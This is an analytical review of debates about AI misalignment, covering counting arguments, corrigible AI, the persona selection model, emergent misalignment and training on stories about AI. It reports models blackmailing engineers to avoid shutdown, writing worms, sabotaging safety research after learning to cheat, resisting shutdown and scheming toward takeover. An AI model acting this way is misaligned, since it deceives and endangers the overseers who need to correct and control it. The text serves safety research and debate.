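Training strengthens whatever led a network to behave well, and many different things could have done so. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may come to care about red barns, or it may instead acquire a taste for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. They think it would most likely acquire many such preferences. Any of them gets the barn painted, so the owner can't tell from the barn which ones the AI has. Inspecting the network doesn't reveal them either. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares the task to predicting people's behaviour from their DNA, and adds that engineers know even less about how a model's billions of connection strengths produce its behaviour.

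These odd preferences do little harm while the AI can only paint a barn. A far more capable system would have other ways to satisfy them, most of which would not involve barns or the people who own them. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. They quote Russell, who observed that a system optimising some variables will often push the others, including ones people care about, to extreme values. They also cite a theorem from linear programming, which guarantees a best solution at an extreme when the system maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints.

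For example, suppose an AI divides 100 units of land between its own projects, which it values at 1 per unit, and people, whom it values at 0.9 per unit. It gets the highest total value by giving its projects all 100 units, even though it cares about people nearly as much. But this depends on every extra unit being worth as much as the last. If value grows with the square root of the land each gets, the AI does best by leaving people about 45 units. Carlsmith is willing to grant that slightly wrong values, pursued hard enough, lead to a worthless outcome, but he considers the appeal to linear functions inadequate and would like someone to work out the claim rigorously.

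Yudkowsky and Soares don't think partial kindness would save anyone. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice, because it could have many other reasons for acting that way. Even an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might give people the same "best" day, repeated for ever. But they don't expect AI to come that close to human values. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current technology is too crude for that. He expects that an AI's goals will look roughly right in training, but that once it has other options, the best ways to satisfy those goals will be ones nobody hoped for.

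The AI would also have to decide that a takeover was worth attempting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one of its many preferences to be open-ended, so that more matter or energy would always satisfy it a little better. Carlsmith replies that an AI can have some interest in power without acting on it. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 10 to the AI and a failed one is worth −40, and its dislike of the methods lowers both values by 2. It will then try only if its chance of success is above 84 per cent. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different systems in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares are considering a machine that would be almost certain to succeed, so even a weak ambition could be enough to make it try. Carlsmith is thinking mainly of less capable systems, which people could still stop and which could help to make their successors safe.

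### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on natural selection as a precedent for training that missed its target. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, so in a loose sense it trained our ancestors to spread their genes. But it gave them hunger, a sweet tooth and sexual desire rather than a desire to spread their genes. In the conditions of the time, those drives usually led to surviving children. People later invented contraception, which lets them satisfy sexual desire without having children. Understanding what natural selection favoured has not made people want it.

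Soares gave a similar example about food on the Clearer Thinking podcast. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, but when they had the technology they made Oreos and Doritos. In the same way, he expects that a small gap between what an AI system pursues and what training rewarded will become large when new technology gives the system new options. He therefore doubts that the helpfulness of today's assistants will last.

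*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a sceptic, makes fun of this reasoning. The pessimist promises empirical evidence, then brings up human evolution. The sceptic had hoped for research on how neural networks learn, and complains of having heard the same analogy to an unrelated field for fifteen years. The complaint is fair, because human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another, but a single case can't show how often this happens. It is also a poor guide to AI if gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections, differs from natural selection in relevant ways.

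Carlsmith argues that evolution could not have made humans care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness during pre-training, before anyone trains it to be an assistant, so later training can build on those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. He claims only that early understanding makes human concepts more likely to shape the system's motives. He also uses "human-like" in a narrow sense, by which an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would have human-like motives if its concept of a paperclip matched ours.

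Developers can also look for unwanted motives during training, which natural selection could not do. Carlsmith notes that a few deliberate tests on our ancestors would have shown clearly that they didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake. An attentive trainer could therefore have caught this kind of failure, provided the creatures were not hiding their motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about concepts in another part of the supplement. They agree that human training data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say this doesn't help much. They compare it to hoping that a million monkeys at typewriters will produce the works of Shakespeare. Settling for the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, improves the odds astronomically, but the monkeys still won't produce it. On their view, a model learns facts about the word "kindness" because they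 help it to predict text, which is very different from pursuing kindness as people understand it.

*Human Values Are Contingent* argues that people acquired empathy by a shortcut. A human brain can model another person's pain with the same machinery that registers its own, because both brains are built alike. An AI doesn't begin with a humanlike brain and has to learn about people from scratch, so gradient descent can't use the shortcut in the same way. This is a good reason not to expect machines to acquire empathy the way people did, but they might acquire it another way, such as through training on billions of descriptions of people's feelings. The comparison with monkeys typing at random is weaker, because the two sides dispute whether training finds goals in anything like a random way.

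### Counting possible goals

The monkey example rests on a counting argument. Far more possible goals would be disastrous for people than good for them, so unless something steers training towards the good ones, an AI will probably end up with a bad one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They focus on a version from an earlier report by Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. According to this version, an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training is over. There are therefore more possible schemers, and other things equal one should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith preferred a looser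 version, which he admitted was "not especially principled". It holds that there seem to be many ways to get a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In their example, which Turner borrowed, a network learned addition from only 992 of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. The number of functions that get those 992 right and give any of the 19,999 possible sums for the rest is about 430 million digits long. Training still found one that works on new sums, so counting the possible functions can be very misleading about what training will produce.

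Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent bad solutions, and so rule out an inability to represent them as the reason training succeeds. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks got the training examples almost perfectly right and did no better than chance on new ones. Their settings were also usually close to those of normal networks. In one test, ordinary training passed many such bad solutions and reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples, while the nearby bad ones scored below 53 per cent.

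Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) demonstrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one joins two random points on the circumference. It is 1/2 if one chooses a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one chooses a random point inside the circle and makes it the middle of the chord. In the same way, nobody can say what share of possible goals is friendly without specifying how training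 picks among them.

From this, Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. But the failure of an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming, and a figure that low needs positive support. They briefly give some, noting for instance that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it can now escape.

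AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes argued in the discussion of the essay that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's settings, and many more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one. Suppose a program is 20 binary digits long. If a rule needs 10 of them, the other 10 can take any value, so 1,024 programs carry it out. If a rule needs 18, only four programs do. Addition is a short rule and a table of arbitrary answers is a very long one, so counting settings predicts that the network will learn to add.

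A proper count may still favour bad goals. Byrnes argued that it takes less information to specify a planner with a random goal than one whose goal is helpfulness. He also argued that training would not remove the random goals, because a capable planner with any of them would see that it should give the right answers for now. This version of the argument applies only to systems that already plan ahead and know that they are in training. Byrnes accepted that counting is negligible evidence where such scheming is not possible, and he was unsure how well his argument applied to the best language models of the time. He also granted that deception takes more computation than honesty, which is some evidence against deception.

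An experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives some support to both sides. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted the new games. But the agent was much too simple to scheme, so the easy fix is weak evidence about systems that might hide their aims.

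*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers actually train models. This middle position seems about right. The author compares minds to animals. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet natural selection has produced legs repeatedly because they are useful. The count shows that friendly goals, like legs, need a process that favours them. Whether pre-training on human text followed by post-training is such a process is an empirical question.

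### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Carlsmith's main response would hold even if he lost all these arguments. He thinks it quite plausible that current methods produce strange motives, and asks whether that would be fatal. His answer uses Yudkowsky's distinction between two kinds of AI that developers might try to build. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want on full reflection, so it would be safe to put in charge of the future even if no one could correct it. A corrigible AI does not share all our values but somehow refrains from taking over. Carlsmith's version of a corrigible AI follows instructions and lets people shut it down or change it.

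Carlsmith acknowledges that strange motives would be ruinous in a sovereign. Human motives with minor flaws could be ruinous too, because the system would pursue them without limit. He points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over, since power would help it do good (an example of instrumental convergence). The AI's ambition therefore causes the takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and its alienness determines only what happens afterwards.

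A corrigible system has the easier task of rejecting rogue actions when it has the chance to take them. Carlsmith hopes it will do this by judging the action itself rather than its long-term results. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't tell a lie today even to avoid telling five next week. Similarly, Carlsmith wants an AI to follow an instruction now even if that means it is shut down and never follows another.

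Carlsmith imagines two AI systems to show why such a rule can work even if an AI's motives are somewhat strange. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain unusual cases. If caring about honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, the schmonest AI may well be safe too. People also disagree about whether some contrived half-truth counts as a lie, and we don't usually conclude that one of them is dangerous. The difference becomes catastrophic only if it arises where the AI could do great harm and leads it to seek power there, rather than merely behave oddly. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly prove that an AI's motives will generalise imperfectly, and do too little to show that the imperfections would lead it to seek power in such situations.

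Carlsmith makes a similar point about pictures of cats. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less exact concept of "cat" than producing the most cat-like image possible, because searching for the maximum turns up images where the concept is slightly wrong. Image classifiers are useful even though doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool them. He suggests that rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising a cat than like producing the most cat-like image.

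Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI which might destroy the world has to be much more reliable than an image classifier. If a system has a 0.01 per cent chance of going rogue at each of 10,000 independent opportunities, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Whether that would be a disaster depends on how much damage one rogue system could do before others stopped it. Carlsmith expects that with systems of intermediate ability, the many well-behaved copies could help people deal with the few that misbehaved. This is much less reassuring for a system that could take over on its first attempt.

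An older difficulty has little to do with alienness and would arise even for a system with an entirely human concept of honesty. Customers will want AI that pursues long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and any rule against seeking power will interfere with that. A system forbidden to lie could look for a route to power that involves no lies, much as Russell's coffee robot could get round a penalty for disabling its off switch. Making the rule absolute creates another problem, because a system that gives infinite weight to never lying may become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says is false. Carlsmith considers these real problems for building corrigible AI.

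He concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation, and that one strange long-term goal could be enough to start it scheming. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems turning down power when their drives are alien. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he shares their alarm at having to try it and wants researchers to use earlier systems to find an alternative.

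According to Carlsmith, who discussed these issues at length with Soares, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better goal for now but expect attempts to build it to fail. Part of their reason, given in the book's supplement, is that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it was more intelligent and had more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no way to go rogue, test it thoroughly at its new level, and only then give it real opportunities, so that it wouldn't gain new abilities and new options at the same time. The procedure is sensible, but it requires developers to know what a system more intelligent than its predecessors can't do, and to wait for the test results even though competitors may not wait.

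A commenter on the essay raised what may be a more serious objection. Developers train AI mainly to achieve results, so most of its intelligence will serve that goal. The rule against rogue behaviour will then only constrain the system's planning from outside, and it will fail as the planning improves. Carlsmith's examples of good behaviour come largely from chatbots, which differ somewhat from agents that developers have rewarded for finishing long tasks.

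### Whether pessimists ignore good news

Carlsmith accuses people who worry about alignment of using evidence selectively. When Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened its users in 2023, they took it as a sign that alignment is hard, but they did not take the scarcity of similar incidents since then as a sign that it is easy. He allows that someone could treat such incidents as mere illustrations and draw no conclusions from any of them. But he argues that anyone who counts bad behavior as evidence should count good behavior too.

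In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that current AI is helpful to most users most of the time. But they argue that ordinary use can't distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one whose odd drives happen to line up with helpfulness, because both would behave well. Only edge cases can distinguish them, and Yudkowsky and Soares find the edge cases worrying. Their first example is Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, engaging in blackmail and writing worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer.

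Invented numbers can illustrate how far this answer works. Suppose a kind AI behaves well in 99 per cent of ordinary conversations and a strange one in 98 per cent. A good conversation then favours kindness by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right to give it little weight. But suppose that in a difficult edge case the kind AI misbehaves 10 per cent of the time and the strange one 50 per cent. Misbehaviour then favours strangeness by 5 to 1, while good behaviour favours kindness by 1.8 to 1. It is therefore reasonable to give a bad result more weight than a good one, but not to ignore good results, since three of them in independent edge cases would outweigh one bad one.

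A pessimist can object that a clever schemer would recognise the test and behave well, so good results prove nothing. That may be true of some systems, but it makes bad results harder to explain, since a clever schemer would not have blackmailed anyone while testers were watching. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay offered a different defence of Yudkowsky and Soares, that they were already pessimistic and the bad cases had hardly changed their minds. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes this position fully consistent by arguing that today's systems are too unlike the dangerous ones to tell us much in either direction. Yudkowsky and Soares can't fully adopt that view, because they write in their supplement that the weirdness of current AI is evidence that it isn't pursuing what its makers intended. Carlsmith's charge is unfair as applied to everyday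 good behaviour, but it holds for good behaviour in hard cases.

The kind of misbehaviour matters as well as the amount. In the incidents Carlsmith reviewed, models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for reasons a person could follow. They were trying to be helpful or harmless, finishing a task, acting out a recognisable character or, on one reading, protecting themselves. He had not seen a model conclude that the world it most wanted would be worthless to people and that it should scheme to bring that world about. Some of the models' private reasoning in an OpenAI and Apollo Research study of scheming struck him as the work of a "strange, alien mind", though he was unsure how to interpret it. He found the lack of clearer cases interesting because models were beginning to acquire the abilities that scheming requires, but he warned that this could change quickly.

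## The account of AI assistants as human-like characters

Carlsmith found that models mostly misbehave for reasons a person could follow. This makes sense if an AI assistant is something like a character in a story, written by a network that learned about people from their writing. Marks and colleagues set out this view in February 2026 as the persona selection model. They work for Anthropic and take many of their examples from its assistant, Claude. A company benefits if people believe its product's failings are familiar and manageable, so it matters that some of the evidence comes from elsewhere.

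Marks and colleagues do not claim the basic idea as their own. The pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators in the 2022 essay "Simulators", and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing. Marks and colleagues explain how training might select the role, collect the evidence and consider what the account leaves out.

### From predicting text to playing the Assistant

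The account begins with pre-training, in which a network learns to model the people whose words it predicts. By the end, it can simulate a huge number of personas, including real people, characters from novels and robots from science fiction.

Developers can get a crude assistant from this network without adjusting any of its connections. They write the opening of a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, insert the user's question and let the network continue the text. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations before the question. The Assistant was helpful in all of them, so the network was likely to continue with another helpful reply.

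Post-training then adjusts the network's connections to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. According to the persona selection model, this changes how the network represents the Assistant, but the network is still simulating a character, and that character stays roughly within the range it could simulate before post-training.

The network and the Assistant are different things. Marks and colleagues compare the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs people can sensibly discuss although he isn't real. They are more wary of attributing goals to the network. Thinking about the Assistant's psychology also helps predict its behavior. For example, if the Assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, it will probably object to being retrained to answer them.

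Yudkowsky and Soares would ask why training should reuse a character when it could produce new drives, like those of their barn painter. DeepMind's chess program shows that a network can learn to pursue a goal without any human example. Marks and colleagues reply that a pre-trained network already has machinery for simulating agents with all sorts of goals, and that developers mostly reward conduct that a helpful and knowledgeable person could show. They conclude that adapting this machinery is the easiest way to earn the reward, and compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

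This reply gives a reason for training to favour some goals over others, which the counting arguments lacked. But the favoured goals are those of characters in human writing, who include malicious people such as Iago as well as caring ones such as Florence Nightingale.

Some odd remarks by assistants fit the account well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. Another Claude model, which was running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. Developers seem to have had little reason to reward any of these statements, but a person in the assistant's position might make them.

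In this account, a "human-like" character is one drawn from human writing, so it can be a cold, single-minded machine of the kind people have often written about. In another case, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's training rewarded it. The model had apparently supplied the kind of goal that an AI with a secret has in the texts it was trained on.

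### Emergent misalignment as a judgement about character

The best evidence for the account comes from experiments that train a model in one narrow bad habit. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training. Anthropic saw something similar when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. According to Marks and colleagues, the model went on to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination.

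The persona selection model explains these results by asking what sort of character would give a particular reply to a particular request. Training on the reply makes the Assistant more like that character. Invented numbers illustrate the inference. Suppose the network initially gives a probability of 0.02 to the Assistant being malicious and 0.98 to its being helpful. A malicious character writes insecure code that nobody requested with a probability of 0.5, and a helpful one does so with a probability of 0.01. After one example of such code, Bayes' rule gives

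P(malicious) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.5

A single example has raised the probability of malice from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, both characters would be equally likely to write it, and the probability would stay at 1 in 50.

Researchers have tested this second prediction by keeping the same insecure code but changing the user's request to ask for it explicitly. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this technique, called inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying. The result is hard to explain if writing bad code simply corrupts a network, because the code was the same in both cases.

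Another experiment counts against the idea that narrow training merely weakens a model's safety training. A model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Weaker safety training would not explain this answer, because no safety rule concerns the number of states. The more natural explanation is that the network had inferred that the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

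A model can also learn about its character from plain statements. Berglund and colleagues trained a network on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." They gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when they told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

The inference depends on which characters the network assigns probability to. Suppose the example also includes a careless programmer, with an initial probability of 0.10 and the same 0.5 chance of writing insecure code, and the helpful character's initial probability falls to 0.88. The same piece of code then raises the probability of malice only to about 0.15, but raises that of carelessness to 0.73. The account therefore implies that errors that look like incompetence should do less damage than errors that look deliberate, which researchers could test directly.

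Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. If it did, a second piece of unrequested insecure code in the two-character example would raise the probability of malice to 0.98, and after thousands of examples the Assistant would be a villain in every conversation. Actual models are less consistent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. It also reports that a model's internal activity on reading a question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the training draws on something already in the network, as the account requires, though this need not be a character.

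### Persona features and vectors

In 2025, Wang and colleagues looked for the character itself inside versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become emergently misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Several features were more active in the misaligned versions, and one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment. In pre-training documents, the same feature became active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

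Changing this feature changed the model's behaviour. That is stronger evidence of a causal role than the correlation, because a feature could become active in a misaligned model without causing anything. The feature also responds to fictional and real villains, which suggests that the narrow training strengthened something the network had learned from text about bad people.

Chen and colleagues extended the finding in the same year to traits that include evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Each trait corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, which they call a persona vector. Adding a multiple of the vector for evil to that activity makes the model behave more wickedly, and subtracting it makes the model behave less so. Instructions, examples in a conversation and training data can also move the model along these directions. The vector for evil breaks down into simpler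 features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active when the model processes ordinary text about those subjects.

Lu and colleagues found a direction in language models' activations that represents the Assistant as a whole. The Assistant is at one end, along with characters like helpful human professionals, and pushing a model towards the other end makes it respond as if it were not an AI assistant. The direction already exists before post-training. Anthropic acknowledges that even the people who shape the Assistant don't fully know who it is.

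The tools used in all this work may be better at finding concepts that people recognise than ones they don't, which would bias the results. An assistant may also have human traits without the stability that makes people's traits a good guide to their conduct. A programmer who starts cutting corners at work does not usually develop a wish to rule the world, but Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the traits of language models as highly fluid and liable to change unexpectedly. The Grok chatbot, for example, briefly called itself "MechaHitler".

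### Training on stories about AI

One of the first things a network learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. If the account is right, the Assistant's conduct should depend on the text about AI in the network's training data, much of which concerns machines like HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), none of whom works for Anthropic, tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing the training data.

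Researchers trained four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion adjustable connections, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices and behaving badly in one version's training text and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions with two possible actions. One action, such as avoiding shutdown, was misaligned but tempting because it would help with many goals. The researchers had based the added documents on some of these questions and held back the rest.

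| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions used for the documents | Misaligned choices, questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to held-out questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. Perhaps the model's training data already contained so much about dangerous machines that adding more made little difference. Stories of good behaviour also helped more than removing discussion of AI, possibly because many of them showed an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it.

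The advantage survived at least a simple form of post-training. When Tice and colleagues instructed the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model trained on examples of good AI behaviour. But the model trained on text about bad AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, which a simple theory of role models would not predict. The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment. The models were choosing between two written answers, which is weak evidence of how an agent would behave over hours of work with real tools.

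OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a harder test with the same documents. The researchers started with a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AI and another on the same number about bad AI, and gave a third no extra documents. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training. On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. On tests of chat behaviour, both copies trained on the extra documents did at least as well as the third, including the one trained on documents about bad AI. In tests of the models as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

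If stories mainly worked by giving the model a character to imitate, stories about villains should have produced a worse assistant. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment might make it more salient to the model, however the AI in them behaves. The results also show that reasoning training can outweigh the effect of such documents. They don't rule out stronger effects from other documents or larger amounts, since the added documents came to only about 340 million tokens.

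Anthropic has had more success with different material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They suspected that Claude treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems in such stories do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude. They then trained a model on stories about AI systems that behaved admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

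Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on dilemmas much like those in the test. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant simply did not misbehave reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included active reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user who faced a dilemma worked as well as training on a set of test-like examples 28 times the size, and produced better results on a broader audit.

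The persona selection model can explain this pattern. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone might be decent, timid or suspicious of a trap, so a bare refusal is weak evidence of its character. Far fewer kinds of character would give good reasons for refusing, or thoughtful advice to someone else. Training on test-like cases also improved the score without reducing misbehaviour on audits that Kutasov and colleagues had kept separate, so a good score alone may be misleading.

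*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. Similarly, two people with different prior beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. But the study comes from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and Marks worked on both this study and that of Kutasov and colleagues, so neither is an independent check on the account.

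Jack Lindsey, who had co-written the account with Marks and Olah, gave a more sceptical assessment in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This counts somewhat against the account, because if post-training refines a single character, an improvement in that character should appear wherever the assistant works.

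Part of the answer may be that bad conduct is stronger evidence about character than good conduct is. In the earlier two-character example, the malicious character was 50 times as likely as the helpful one to write insecure code unasked. The helpful character was only about twice as likely to write secure code, because the malicious one also wrote it half the time. Undoing the effect of one bad example would therefore take six good ones. A network may also play somewhat different characters as a chat companion and as a coding agent, and training may improve one without affecting the other. The account could accommodate that, but assessors could then no longer predict all of a network's behaviour by getting to know one Assistant.

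### What might lie behind the character

Even understanding the Assistant perfectly would not be enough if something else in the system had goals of its own. A popular picture shows the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a smiling mask. The mask is the Assistant, and the monster plays the part for inscrutable reasons and could one day take the mask off. This is the purest form of the alien framing, and nothing a user sees in ordinary conversation rules it out.

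At the other extreme is the view that the network is a neutral simulator, which Marks and colleagues compare to an operating system. The network works out what the character would probably do without preferring any outcome, so all the goals in the system belong to the characters. On this view, making an AI safe means giving the Assistant safe intentions.

Several positions fall in between. Another human-like character might be playing the Assistant, as when a model pretends to accept training it objects to. Or the network might be writing a story in which a sincerely helpful Assistant later becomes corrupt, like the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*. That Assistant would not be planning to become corrupt, so examining its intentions would not reveal the danger.

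On another view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who sincerely doesn't know, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character is dishonest, so a search for a dishonest character would find nothing.

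Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that bears on the two extremes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user proposes to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant will work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice; if tails, it will write a program to calculate how best to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user announces the result, and the network continues it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The preference persisted across 50 versions that used different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The pre-trained network that developers turned into the assistant typically gave the two outcomes about even chances.

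A neutral simulator should treat the coin as fair, especially when it is writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. The experiment is therefore evidence against the purest version of that picture. It provides little support for a shoggoth, an alien behind the Assistant's mask, because the network favoured the outcome the Assistant would favour. The Assistant's preferences may have affected the network's other writing, or the network may have learned to write stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Evidence for a shoggoth would be a consistent preference outside the Assistant's lines that the Assistant doesn't share.

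So far, there is little sign of one. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual dialogue format, the network treated the request as part of a computer file and filled in the file's technical details. Outside conversations, it mostly behaves like the text predictor it was before post-training, though there are exceptions, such as a strong reluctance to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax.

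The account is also difficult to refute. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning but answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute this and other strange errors by assistants to a network that is trying to portray a plausible character but lacks the skill. They may well be right about this case. But if familiar behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour is explained as a poor performance, almost nothing could count against it. A better test would be whether an assistant skilfully and persistently pursues a goal that neither the training text nor the developers' rewards would lead anyone to expect of the Assistant character.

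More reinforcement learning could produce such a case. The less a model learns from scratch in post-training, the more of its behaviour as an assistant should come from characters it learned in pre-training. Evidence on how much post-training teaches from scratch is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. An agent trained to interpret genomic data or run hundreds of factories would have few human examples to draw on, and imitating a person might not be the easiest way to earn its reward. However, writing about today's assistants enters the training text of later ones, which may give future networks a more definite AI character to reuse.

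Marks and colleagues say their intuitive impression is that their account did not become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. Developers have continued to increase it since then.

### Ambition, resentment and paranoia

If the account is broadly correct, dangerous behaviour will have causes that people recognise, such as the ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment that Marks and colleagues list. An assessor can look for these traits in an assistant's behaviour, and can use human writing about ambitious or resentful people to find the matching patterns inside the network. This is a practical advantage over the alien framing, where the assessor has no such list to start from.

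An AI assistant could act resentfully even if it feels nothing. A network that models the Assistant as human-like may predict that it would resent menial work it never agreed to do, and may then generate an Assistant that takes revenge on its developer. Training the Assistant to deny having feelings could make this worse, because the network might infer that the Assistant has them and is hiding them. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

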